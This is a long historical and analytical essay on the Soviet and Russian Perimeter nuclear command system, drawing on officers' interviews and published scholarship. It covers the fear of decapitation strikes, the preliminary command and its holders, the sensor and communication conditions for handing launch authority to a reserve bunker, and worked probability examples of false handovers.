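# The Soviet Perimeter system and the officers kept in its launch decision

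## Why Soviet planners feared losing the power to retaliate

Perimeter is a command system that the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s and 1980s so that its surviving nuclear missiles would still launch if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Russia kept it after the Soviet collapse. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which oper, among other things, the land-based long-range missiles, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that the system was on combat duty. The journalist David Hoffman gives the usual short account of the design in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*. He writes that Soviet leaders first planned a fully automatic system, had second thoughts, and built a semi-automatic one that leaves the outcome to three duty officers in an underground bunker. The name "Dead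 Hand" fits only the fully automatic trigger, which would have launched the missiles with no human act once someone had switched it on, though many writers use it for the whole of Perimeter.

A state that cannot stop a nuclear attack can still deter one if the enemy expects ruinous retaliation, and a system like Perimeter is meant to preserve that threat. To retaliate, the state needs weapons that survive the attack, a surviving person with the authority to fire them, and a working link between the two. An enemy who cannot destroy all the weapons may therefore attack the people and the links instead, which strategists call a decapitation strike.

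General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich served on the General Staff, the highest Soviet military command body, from 1964 to 1990. In interviews collected for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*), he said his colleagues had considered two theories of attack. A counterforce strike would target the missile silos. At first they estimated that it took three warheads to disable one silo, so the attacker would use up more warheads than he had left. A decapitation strike would target the control systems. Danilevich included in it high-altitude nuclear bursts, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable the electronics in command posts and on board missiles.

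The Soviet Union was vulnerable to a strike on its leadership because so few people could order a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the reference book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, states that because decisions were so centralised, losing the central command post and the top leaders could have prevented any retaliation.

### Three moments to launch

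A country under missile attack can respond at three different moments. Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s, defined the Russian terms for these in handwritten notes on a book by Pavel Podvig and other specialists in Russian nuclear forces.

- Launch on warning is *vstrechnyy udar*, roughly a "meeting strike". The missiles leave after sensors have reported an attack but before any warhead explodes.
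- Launch under attack is *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, a "retaliatory-meeting strike". The first warheads have exploded and others are still on the way. In Khromov's account those explosions are what settles that the attack is real.
- Retaliation after ride-out is *otvetnyy udar*, a "retaliatory strike". The country absorbs the whole attack and fires whatever it has left.

Khromov regarded retaliating after riding out an attack as the primary option. It gives leaders more time, and its technical demands are easier to meet. Launching under attack requires faster command links and missiles that can take off amid nuclear explosions. He thought having both options would leave an attacker less sure of what a strike would achieve.

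Other officers used the words differently, which causes much confusion. When Danilevich spoke to Hines and colleagues of an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike, he meant a launch on data from the early-warning system, which Khromov calls launch on warning. Whether Moscow would have launched on warning alone is still disputed.

In the early 1960s none of the three was practical. Danilevich recalled that crews needed five to six hours to fuel a missile and two or three more to attach the warhead. A force that slow could not count on firing after an attack, so the aim was to strike just before the enemy did. Around 1970 the Soviet Union acquired missiles that were kept in their silos with fuel and warhead already on board and could launch within a minute or two. Retaliation became possible, and by the early 1980s, Danilevich said, the General Staff had dropped the pre-emptive strike from its studies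 and exercises. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, date Brezhnev's renunciation of pre-emption to 1980. The change made the chain of command more important, because somebody had to survive the enemy's attack to give the order to retaliate.

### The exercise of 1972

By then, Soviet leaders had seen an estimate of what they would have left after an American first strike. In 1972 the General Staff held the last of three exercises on the subject, and Leonid Brezhnev, the head of the Communist Party, attended with Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin and Defence Minister Andrei Grechko. Danilevich, who was there, described the day to Hines and colleagues twenty years later.

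The computer model assumed that the United States had fired 70 per cent of its strategic arsenal. The simulated strike reduced the Soviet armed forces to a thousandth of their former strength, killed 80 million citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of industrial capacity. Radiation over the European part of the country reached 3,000 roentgens, several times a lethal dose. Danilevich described Brezhnev and Kosygin as "visibly terrified".

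The exercise also included three real launches of missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev was to press the button. He went pale, his hand shook, and he asked Grechko several times whether pressing it would have real consequences: "Andrei Antonovich, are you sure this is just an exercise?"

All this comes from Danilevich's memory alone, and his two accounts differ in some details. In an interview three months later, he broke the military losses down by service and gave a range of 400 to 3,000 roentgens. In both accounts, he said the results shocked the leadership. He added that the staff "buried" the study as bad for morale, that later models contained coefficients to make the damage look smaller, and that the political leadership never took part in such an exercise again.

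If that is right, the people who would have had minutes to order a nuclear strike had little practice at it. Danilevich doubted more generally that plans would work when the time came. In the end, he said, "you might not find the man who will press that button". The Soviet Union could lose the power to retaliate most obviously if its leader was killed, but also if he survived and failed to act in time.

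### What raised the fear

Danilevich said the General Staff of the 1970s thought the United States was extending its lead in fields that included missile accuracy, naval strategic systems, command and control, and missiles that carried several warheads for separate targets.

Submarines made it especially hard to guarantee even a few minutes' warning. A submarine could fire from much nearer than a silo in North Dakota, and as its missiles became more accurate, they could threaten hardened command bunkers. Soviet satellites did not cover all the ocean from which it might fire, so the warning might have to come from radar alone, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The Soviet Union decided in 1967 to build an early-warning system, and by August 1970 it had two radars working, near Murmansk and Riga, according to Ryabikhin. Radar gave little time, and Danilevich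 put the warning from the Riga radar at five or ten minutes.

Then American policy seemed to turn towards the leaders themselves. President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 in July 1980. Published accounts of this secret order described selective nuclear strikes and suggested that the United States would target the Soviet leadership and its command system early in a war. General-Colonel Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that the directive did influence thinking in the General Staff. He also called it futile, because the Soviet Union had a system that could launch its remaining missiles with every leader dead. (He described that system as automatic, which other witnesses deny.)

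In late 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American purpose was political, to tie the fate of the United States more closely to that of its allies and make NATO's deterrent more credible. Moscow saw an accurate weapon that could arrive within minutes and was suited to a first strike. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines and colleagues that Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so they could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow. He added that in a war NATO would have to fire them early or risk losing them to advancing Warsaw Pact troops.

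A weak point in Kataev's argument is that his conclusion holds only if the Pershing II could fly farther than the United States said. The stated range was about 1,800 kilometres, which is too short to reach Moscow from bases in West Germany.

Estimates of the flight time differ, though not by much:

- Danilevich said six minutes to "vitally important regions" of the Soviet Union, against 32 to 35 minutes for Soviet missiles flying to the United States.
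- The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviewed the episode for the White House, put it at as little as eight minutes to hardened targets in the western Soviet Union, as The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* reports. The same review credited Soviet satellites and radars with 15 to 30 minutes' warning of other American attacks.
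- A history of the period from the CIA says under ten minutes, with little or no warning for the command bunkers.

It is harder to establish how frightened Soviet officials really were. Korobushin said he firmly believed that the United States was ready to strike first from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Kataev remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" when his department kept someone on duty every night. In a study of the 1983 war scare, the CIA (1997) concluded that Soviet alarm was closer to genuine fear than to propaganda. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, thinks it was both.

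Danilevich disagreed with his fellow officers. He granted that 1983 was very tense but said there was never a war scare in the General Staff. He suspected the KGB, the security service, of exaggerating military matters it did not understand.

These accounts can be reconciled, because planners may prepare for an attack they do not expect. Danilevich said that Soviet military planning started from the question "What if?", and he traced the habit to the German invasion of 1941. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, dates Perimeter to the 1970s, when Soviet designers wanted to keep a sudden strike from paralysing the arsenal. The Pershing missiles and Directive 59 came too late to explain the system's origin, but the events of 1980 and 1983 intensified the existing worry.

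### Korobushin's timeline

Figures that Korobushin gave in December 1992 for an attack by long-range missiles from the United States illustrate the worry. Satellites would detect the launch about 30 minutes before impact. Commanders would not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had established the missiles' path, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. The leaders might then take more than ten minutes to decide. Their order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to be ready.

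He thought that this was "more than enough time", but subtracting ten minutes, 13 seconds and 60 seconds from 14 minutes leaves only 2 minutes 47 seconds. The margin would be smaller if the decision took more than ten minutes, as he said it might, and the calculation assumes that somebody can reach the leaders at once.

Put a Pershing II into the same sequence, with the middle estimate of its flight time, and the margin is gone.

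| Step | Long-range missiles (Korobushin's figures) | Pershing II with an eight-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite sees the launch | about 30 minutes before impact | 8 minutes before impact at best |
| Radar confirms the attack | about 14 minutes before impact | later than that |
| Leaders decide | more than 10 minutes | more than 10 minutes |
| Order reaches the launch sites | 13 seconds | 13 seconds |
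| Missiles become ready | 60 seconds | 60 seconds, but most silos are out of the Pershings' range |
| Time to spare | less than 2 minutes 47 seconds | none: the order would come more than 2 minutes too late |

Six, eight and ten minutes are all shorter than the time Korobushin allowed for the decision alone, so the choice between them matters little here. With six minutes, the leaders would have had 5 minutes 47 seconds to hear of the attack, believe the report and give the order, and only if a sensor detected the launch at once. Danilevich said Soviet air defences were not designed to detect such missiles.

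The Pershings would have left most of the Soviet arsenal untouched, with the silos intact and their crews alive. But they would have killed the few people in Moscow who could order a launch.

One solution was to decide faster, on the first report from the sensors. Danilevich said that officers distrusted this because the sensors raised false alarms, and he mentioned flocks of geese as a cause. The other solution, which Perimeter used, was to make it possible for a valid order to go out after the leaders had died.

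According to Ryabikhin, the first rocket units used a simple command system borrowed from the artillery. Perimeter grew out of a later system, Signal, which dates from 1967 and carried orders from the high command to the missile units. By Danilevich's account, engineers automated the transmission of orders and duplicated it over many telephone and radio channels, then added missiles that would broadcast the order in flight. A network like Signal could deliver an order faster, but someone at the top still had to issue it.

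### How the record reached the West

Almost nothing known about Perimeter comes from official Soviet or Russian papers. Most of the evidence comes from the memories of a few men, and it reached Western readers by three routes.

One source was the set of interviews already quoted. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment paid the contractor BDM to question Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials about the Cold War. John Hines and his colleagues began the interviews in about 1989 and finished their report in 1995, and the National Security Archive first made it public in 2009. Hines and colleagues acknowledged that some interviews survive as transcripts of tapes, some as notes, and some as summaries the interviewer wrote from memory. They tried to question people alone but did not always manage it. The record of Korobushin's interview, for example, comes from notes, and Kataev was in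 the room and joined in. Burr and Savranskaya add the usual cautions about oral history, that time had passed and that people recall selectively.

Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and a Pentagon official before he joined the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, according to The Independent. He held scores of long interviews with officers in charge of the Russian arsenal, and his article in the *New York Times* of 8 October 1993 made the system public. It described thousands of warheads that would launch automatically if the top commanders died. The next day, the Roanoke Times (1993) reported that American intelligence analysts were doubtful, and that some thought such a system unlikely but possible.

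The remaining source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had worked on nuclear command systems. He began to publish on the subject himself in the early 1990s. His disclosures and Blair's attracted little notice. Thompson (2009) asked former senior State Department and White House officials about Perimeter for an article in *Wired*, and they said they had never heard of it.

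| Witness | Post | Source of the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces; also director of the General Staff's research centre for operations and strategy | BDM interview, 1992 |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff officer, 1964–1990; assistant for doctrine and strategy to two of its chiefs | BDM interviews, 1990 and 1992 |
| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser to the head of the Central Committee's defence industry department | BDM interviews |
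| Viktor Surikov | President of the Institute for Defense Studies in Moscow | BDM interview |
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel, Strategic Rocket Forces; specialist in command systems | His own publications |
| Gennady Khromov | Worked with the Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s | Notes and conversations with Podvig |

Korobushin was responsible for the controls of the rocket forces, Danilevich wrote doctrine, and Kataev worked for the Party, so each saw the system from a different position. Later books and articles add less independent support than their number suggests. For example, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, one of the most careful descriptions in print, draws mainly on Blair and Yarynich and states in its notes that almost no public information exists on the Russian command system.

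## How leaders switch the system on

In peacetime, a Soviet leader's order to launch nuclear weapons would have had no effect, because the command network could not carry it. "You could press the button, but then nothing happens," Pavel Podvig said of the Russian network in an interview for Michigan Public's *As Russia's Ukraine war intensifies, some warn nuclear escalation is possible* (2022). The first human decision in Perimeter is to issue what Podvig calls the preliminary command, which connects the network so that it can carry a launch order. By his account, this command also authorises a reserve command post to retaliate if the leaders die.

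### From the radar to the missile crews

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the fullest recent description of the normal chain, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* adds some details. Parts of both are inference. The sequence runs roughly like this:

1. The early-warning centre raises an alarm and grades it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
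2. Higher command posts in the air defence forces may check the alarm before they pass it on. An alarm for a massive launch may go up automatically.
3. Duty officers at the General Staff's central command post assess it. Terminals called Krokus show senior officers the size of the attack and where the warheads will probably land.
4. The duty officer sets up a conference call over Kavkaz, a secure network for the leadership. Podvig believes the call had to include the General Secretary (now the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
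5. If they agree, they send the preliminary command from their Chegets, the portable terminals that newspapers call nuclear briefcases.
6. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.
7. The leaders order a launch, and the General Staff sends the order and the release codes to the missile units, submarines and bombers.

Kazbek is the whole command network, which links everyone who controls the strategic forces. The briefcases were a late addition to it. In a Washington Post article that Senator Roberts (1998) put into the Congressional Record in *NATO Expansion*, David Hoffman reported that the briefcases entered service just as Mikhail Gorbachev took office. He did so in March 1985, a few months after the November 1984 exercise of Perimeter. Hoffman added that a briefcase can only give permission to fire, while the General Staff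 controls the launch itself and its ciphers.

Perimeter joins this chain in two places. At step 5, the preliminary command gives the reserve post its conditional authority. At step 7, if the ordinary channels are gone, command missiles send the order directly to the silos. The reserve post has no role as long as the leaders and the central command post survive. Podvig uses the name Perimeter only for the command missiles and their radio link, which explains some of his objections to other accounts of it.

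### The preliminary command

Accounts of who may issue the command differ slightly. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reserves it for the supreme commander, the country's leader, who acts on advice from the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig's later work describes it as closer to a joint act. In 2019 a reader of his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, asked what would have stopped a General Secretary from skipping the preliminary order and launching at once. Podvig answered that nobody could launch anything without that order. He added that the designers had made sure the General Secretary did not hold sole authority.

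He was more guarded in 2025, when he called the point about sole authority "almost certain" and said there was no reliable information on exactly who had to join the call. Ryabikhin writes that permission takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two of the three Chegets. These accounts are consistent if the leader's consent was necessary but not sufficient.

Gennady Khromov told Podvig in 2002 that the designers had studied how many people should take part in the decision. Their safety target was that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

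The command connects the links of the network so that a launch order and release codes can pass through it. Podvig presumes that it also removes some safety locks. Because the command does not itself launch missiles, he thinks leaders would not find it prohibitively hard to give. If the forces were already on high alert in a crisis, the leader could give it before any sensor had detected a missile.

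*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a further safeguard. Even after the preliminary command, the leader could not order a launch until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. In a Soviet first strike there would be no such signal, so staff at the central command post would have to generate it manually, on orders from both the leader and the defence minister. This meant the leader could not start a nuclear war alone.

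The preliminary command also lets the reserve post order a launch with its own codes if nuclear explosions have occurred and it has lost contact with the leadership and the central command post. Podvig treats this authority as part of the command, while *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* treats it as a separate grant that the leader would probably make at the same time. The difference matters because, if the two acts are separate, leaders could ready their missiles without delegating launch authority to the reserve post. Published evidence does not settle which version is right.

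It is also unclear how leaders would take the authority back. Podvig's description of the procedure includes no recall order. Valery Yarynich, the rocket forces colonel, wrote in his 2003 book on nuclear command that the system returns to its initial status if no evidence of explosions appears within a certain period. A reader quotes the passage beneath Ryabikhin's essay. The authority would then lapse by itself, but in that passage Yarynich does not say after how long. Leaders may not need a recall order while they remain in contact, since the reserve post cannot act until it has lost contact with them. A recall would matter most if they were alive but unable to reach the post, in which case they could not send one.

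Yarynich and Podvig use the term "preliminary command" differently. Yarynich used it for an order that raises the alert level of the forces in a crisis, and he split what Podvig means by it into a "permission" and a "direct command". In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent such an alert order to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. One division obeyed it and the others recognised it as a mistake. A reader who takes Yarynich's term in Podvig's sense would wrongly conclude that the Soviet Union had once unlocked its arsenal by accident.

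### Blair's "fail deadly" message

Blair described the first step differently in 1993. In his account, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station, containing part of the unlock codes that the General Staff keeps to stop lower units from launching on their own. The station then needs no further instructions, and it assembles a complete launch order if its instruments register nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. Blair thought that in a real crisis the message would go from the General Staff's underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker at Chekhov, 40 miles to the south.

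Blair and Podvig agree that the remote post can do nothing until someone at the top acts, and that even then it needs explosions and silence from Moscow. Podvig describes political and military leaders opening the whole network, whereas Blair describes staff officers arming one station. These could be successive steps, with the leaders giving permission and the General Staff then sending the codes, but neither writer says so.

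| Message | Sender | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alert order (Yarynich's "preliminary command") | The leader, or for some steps the General Staff | Raises the readiness of the forces |
| Preliminary command (Podvig) | The leader, with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | Connects the network and authorises a reserve command post |
| "Fail deadly" message (Blair) | General Staff | Gives a radio station part of the unlock codes |
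| Launch order | The leaders through the General Staff, or the reserve post if it has lost them | Fires the missiles |

Sources disagree about whether the officers needed political authorisation. Podvig writes that the preliminary command requires the national leadership's authorisation. Blair wrote that the military in both Russia and the United States had custody of every code needed for an all-out attack, although many people believed only the presidents had them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* agrees with Blair and says the General Staff can start a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities".

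Some of this conflict disappears if Podvig is describing the procedure and Blair the physical possession of codes, because an organisation that holds the codes might be able to do what its rules forbid. But Podvig also says that the equipment itself cannot execute a launch before the preliminary command. That is a claim about hardware, so the two positions cannot be fully reconciled.

### August 1991

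The coup against Gorbachev is the closest thing to a test of these claims. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony that the plotters' prosecutors later published.

Nine General Staff officers had gone with Gorbachev on holiday to Foros in Crimea, and three at a time kept watch over his Cheget. At 16:32 on 18 August, their equipment showed that they had lost every line except a radio telephone to the local exchange. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the watch commander that this was as it should be and would last 24 hours. The next day the General Staff flew the crew and the terminal, its memory now blank, back to Moscow.

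Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the General Staff division that ran the president's link, testified that losing the president's terminal disabled the whole system, making it "impossible to implement command and control". According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow then shut down the two remaining Chegets, which belonged to the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, both supporters of the coup. Well-informed sources also described a pact among the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force to keep the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces.

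All this supports Podvig. Two of the three men on the call were on the same side, yet they could not use the system without the president. But Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, said the General Staff could have launched a retaliatory strike without the president's authorisation. He might have meant under authority granted in advance, but there is no sign that Gorbachev had granted any that August. Or he might have known of an emergency arrangement that Boldyrev did not mention. Hoffman also reported that the General Staff may act on its own "in some circumstances", but did not say which.

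### What leaders hand over

Leaders who give the preliminary command still decide whether to launch for as long as they can be reached, and they may decide to do nothing. Khromov thought Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion on their territory, and Podvig presumes they would have taken it for an accident.

If the leaders are cut off, they hand over that judgement to the officers in the reserve post, who would have to decide whether one explosion was an accident or the start of a war without being able to ask anyone. The leaders also could not bargain with the enemy or negotiate an end to the war if their own bunker no longer heard from them. In return, they no longer have to order a launch themselves before the first warhead lands, which Podvig considers a relief from pressure.

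### Too early, too late or not at all

Activating the system early in a crisis gives leaders time to confer, but an enemy who notices the forces going on high alert may take it as preparation for a strike. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says leaders can be expected to weigh this risk before they raise the alert. Also, if the authority lapses as Yarynich described, leaders who activated the system too soon would have to renew it. An attack that killed them after it lapsed but before they renewed it would leave the bunker without authority.

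A long activation carries a second risk. A broken cable or a coup can cut the leaders off as completely as a bomb, as the events at Foros showed. Had the preliminary command been in force that week, the loss of contact with Gorbachev might have partly met one of the bunker's conditions. However, the central command post in Moscow was still working, and there had been no explosions.

The equipment could also change state on its own. Robert Bykov, a retired colonel who had worked on command electronics until 1991, told Hoffman that a few silos or regiments had spontaneously reported being in "combat mode". He said the main system could stop any accidental launch. At other times, the central system slipped into a neutral state and could not send commands. During an attack, that fault would have kept the leaders from activating anything.

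Leaders who activate the system late face the same shortage of time as in Korobushin's timeline. Giving the preliminary command is an easier decision than ordering a launch, but someone must still find the leaders, connect them and get their agreement. Hoffman reported that in January 1997, when no attack was under way, Defence Minister Igor Rodionov could not reach the ailing Boris Yeltsin by telephone. Rodionov instead wrote him a letter warning that the nuclear command system was falling apart.

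The worst case for Perimeter is a surprise strike that kills the leaders before they can switch it on. On Podvig's account, the network would still be in its peacetime state, so the reserve post would have no authority to act and intact missiles with surviving crews would stay in their silos. Perimeter therefore protects against decapitation only if the leaders have some warning, from a crisis or from radar. Soviet planners expected to have that warning because they thought nuclear war would grow out of a serious confrontation and rated an unprovoked attack as very unlikely. If Maslyukov was right, the General Staff could have retaliated even without the leaders, provided it had survived in Moscow.

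### Whether anyone has activated it

There is no public evidence that a leader has ever given the preliminary command outside an exercise. Podvig finds no sign that the General Staff considered it during the false satellite alarm of September 1983. Two earlier false alarms, in January 1978 and March 1979, did not set off the launch procedure either, although the 1978 alarm reached the General Staff.

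The events of January 1995 are more disputed. Russian radar picked up a large research rocket from Norway, and Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Hoffman reported this as a real alert, with the command system operating in combat mode. Podvig doubts that the briefcases came on that day. He found no disinterested source to confirm it, and some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even in Hoffman's account, nobody gave the preliminary command.

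In February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, Vladimir Putin ordered a "special regime of combat duty" for Russia's deterrent forces. In Defense One's *What Just Happened With Putin's Nuclear Forces?* (2022), Podvig said his best guess was that the order switched the command system from a state in which it could not transmit launch orders to one in which it could. If so, this would be the closest known case to a real activation. But Podvig told Michigan Public that a later defence ministry statement implied the order may only have added people to the duty crews.

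In September 2026, press reports said that Russia had "reactivated" the Dead Hand. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) explains that Russia had upgraded a bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, and that the system had never gone out of service. This is different from leaders switching the system on, because a system can be on duty for decades, with crews at their posts, while nobody has given it authority to launch. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports a more serious claim from one of Perimeter's developers, that the modernised version can go ahead without a final human decision, though the developer also says that someone must first activate it in the relevant mode.

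## How the system tests for a nuclear attack and a dead leadership

Switching Perimeter on starts a check on two things: whether nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's soil, and whether anyone in Moscow can still order retaliation. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives the best-known description of this check. His main informant was Valery Yarynich, although the article does not attribute every step to him. Written out as a program, it looks roughly like this:

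```
if the system is off:
    do nothing

while the system is on:
    if sensors indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil:
        if no link to the General Staff works:
            pass launch authority to the bunker
        else if 15 to 60 minutes go by with no further sign of attack:
            stand down
        else:
            keep checking
    else:
        keep checking
```

The "keep checking" lines are an inference from the rest. Thompson also hedges the waiting time with "likely", so it may be an estimate. The system waits because, if a bomb has gone off but the line to the General Staff still works and nothing more happens, there are presumably living officers who can order any retaliation themselves. But "if there are explosions and all communications are broken", Yarynich said, the people in the bunker can launch. He stressed the word "can" because the choice is still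 theirs.

In a version that the Soviet Union rejected, the command missiles would have launched unless a stop order arrived within a set period, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

Accounts of the conditions differ on where the explosions must happen and on whose silence counts.

| Account | Where the explosions must be | Who must have fallen silent |
|---|---|---|
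| Thompson | Soviet soil | The General Staff's war room |
| *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* | National territory | The supreme commander |
| Podvig | National territory | The leadership and the General Staff's central command post |
| Blair | "In the vicinity" of the radio station | The General Staff |

These differences could change the outcome. Gorbachev's isolation at Foros, with the central command post still working, would have met the silence condition in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* but not in the other three accounts. The area monitored also matters, because a bomb on Vladivostok would hit national territory but land far from a radio station outside Moscow. Sensors across the whole country would detect more attacks but also more accidents, and their readings would have to travel over long lines that the attack might cut.

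### What the sensors pick up

Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors. Korobushin's list included light, and Kataev described triggers at each command missile. Soviet specifications for these sensors are not public, but they rely on the same physics as other sensors, and each type has its own false alarms and blind spots.

| Sensor | What it registers | What else could set it off | What it could miss |
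|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shaking as the shock enters the ground | Earthquakes, mine blasts, heavy conventional bombing | A burst high in the air |
| Light | Two flashes in quick succession | Lightning, sunlight, a large meteor | An explosion behind cloud or hills |
| Radiation | A pulse of gamma rays and neutrons, then fallout | A reactor accident, fallout from far away | A distant burst whose fallout drifts elsewhere |
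| Pressure | The blast wave | An exploding ammunition depot, a large meteor | A distant or very high burst |

Of these signals, the double flash is the hardest to imitate. It occurs because the expanding shock wave briefly hides the fireball. AWDREY, a British Cold War instrument, used photocells to look for this pattern and could detect an explosion 150 miles away in good visibility. The American Bomb Alarm System, which operated in the 1960s, sent its report down a telephone or telegraph line before the blast could destroy the sensor. Its designers had to prevent lightning, sunlight and electrical surges from triggering it.

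The timing of the signals could also help distinguish a nuclear explosion from other events. For an explosion 30 kilometres away, the flash arrives at once, the ground shakes within several seconds, and the blast wave follows after about a minute and a half. An earthquake that coincided with an unrelated reactor leak would not produce that sequence. None of the witnesses mentions whether Perimeter's equipment checked for it.

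They also leave out how many sensors had to agree, which affects the error rate more than the quality of any one instrument. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four sensors gives a false alarm in 1 trial out of 100 and detects 90 per cent of real explosions, and that their errors are independent. If any one sensor is enough to signal an attack, a false alarm occurs in about 4 trials out of 100, and only 1 real explosion in 10,000 is missed. If all four must agree, false alarms fall to 1 in 100 million, but about a third of real explosions are missed.

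A large meteor could trigger several sensors at once, because it produces both light and a pressure wave. Barrett's 2016 paper for the RAND Corporation, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, cites an asteroid that exploded over the central Pacific in October 1990 with the energy of more than a kiloton of explosive. American satellites first registered it as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to establish what it was. According to Barrett, about eight such explosions occur worldwide each year, and about one a year is 20 kilotons or more.

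Very few of these asteroid explosions would happen near Moscow. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres around the city covers about 1/16,000 of the Earth's surface. If asteroids arrive evenly across the globe, an explosion of a kiloton or more would occur above that circle about once in 2,000 years, and one of 20 kilotons or more about once in 16,000 years. Even then, the bunker would receive launch authority only if Perimeter were switched on and the links to Moscow were dead.

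### Why a dead line proves little

An operator who gets no answer on a telephone line cannot tell why. Somebody may have cut the line on purpose, as at Foros, or the command system may have entered the neutral state that the Federation of American Scientists calls "loss of regime". Russian officials have repeatedly denied that the command system is weakening. Barrett adds that a crisis could overload the channels and attract cyberattacks, so links may be most likely to fail when leaders have switched the system on.

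Leaders may also be alive somewhere the bunker cannot contact. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes airborne and rail-mobile command centres that could deploy in a crisis, and a protected station near Moscow that members of the leadership could move to. If the bunker's equipment tests only the line to the General Staff's war room, the loss of that line may show only that the war room has been destroyed.

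Loss of communication is, by itself, weak evidence that the leaders are dead. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that on each day of a crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack has killed the leaders and cut all the links to them, and a 1 in 100 chance that all the links fail for some other reason. In a million such days, the links would be down because of an attack on about 100 days and for other reasons on about 10,000. Someone who concluded from the dead links alone that the leaders were dead would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

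That is why Perimeter also requires an explosion. Nuclear explosions are so rare that a real one greatly changes the odds. But an explosion also makes the silence less informative, because a bomb near Moscow can cut the lines without killing anyone in the command post. If the links always fail when the leaders die, and fail half the time when they survive, then silence only doubles the odds that they are dead.

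Danilevich expected a decapitation strike to include high-altitude nuclear bursts. These add another difficulty, because a single burst could cut off a command post's communications without hurting anyone inside.

### How one cause can meet every condition

Requiring several conditions at once is a standard way to get a very low error rate out of imperfect equipment. To see the effect, suppose that each of three conditions (the system is on, the sensors report an explosion, the links are silent) is falsely met once in 100 trials. If the errors are independent, all three are falsely met together once in a million trials:

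1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Without independence the multiplication is wrong. The next table uses the same made-up figures and changes only the circumstances.

| Situation | System on | Sensors report an explosion | Links silent | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, unrelated faults | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Crisis, leaders have switched it on | Certain | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
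| Crisis, and a conventional strike has cut the links | Certain | 1 in 100 | Certain | 1 in 100 |
| Crisis, and one accidental nuclear explosion has cut the links | Certain | Certain | Certain | Certain |

In a crisis, the system would be activated deliberately, so the activation step would no longer protect against a false alarm, which removes a factor of 100. A conventional strike on Moscow's communications removes another factor of 100. The remaining 1 in 100 is probably too low, because heavy bombing also shakes the ground and produces pressure waves. Sensors would have to rely on light and radiation to tell a bunker-busting bomb from a small nuclear weapon.

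In the last row, every instrument works correctly. There was a nuclear explosion, and the links are dead. The mistake is the conclusion that an enemy has attacked, which better sensors cannot correct.

The overall risk depends on how often the shared cause occurs. If an accidental explosion that also cuts the links happens in 1 crisis out of 1,000, the total chance of a false handover per crisis is

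0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. Making the sensors ten times more reliable would only improve this to about 1 in 990, because nearly all the risk now comes from the accident. Making accidental explosions half as frequent would cut it almost in half.

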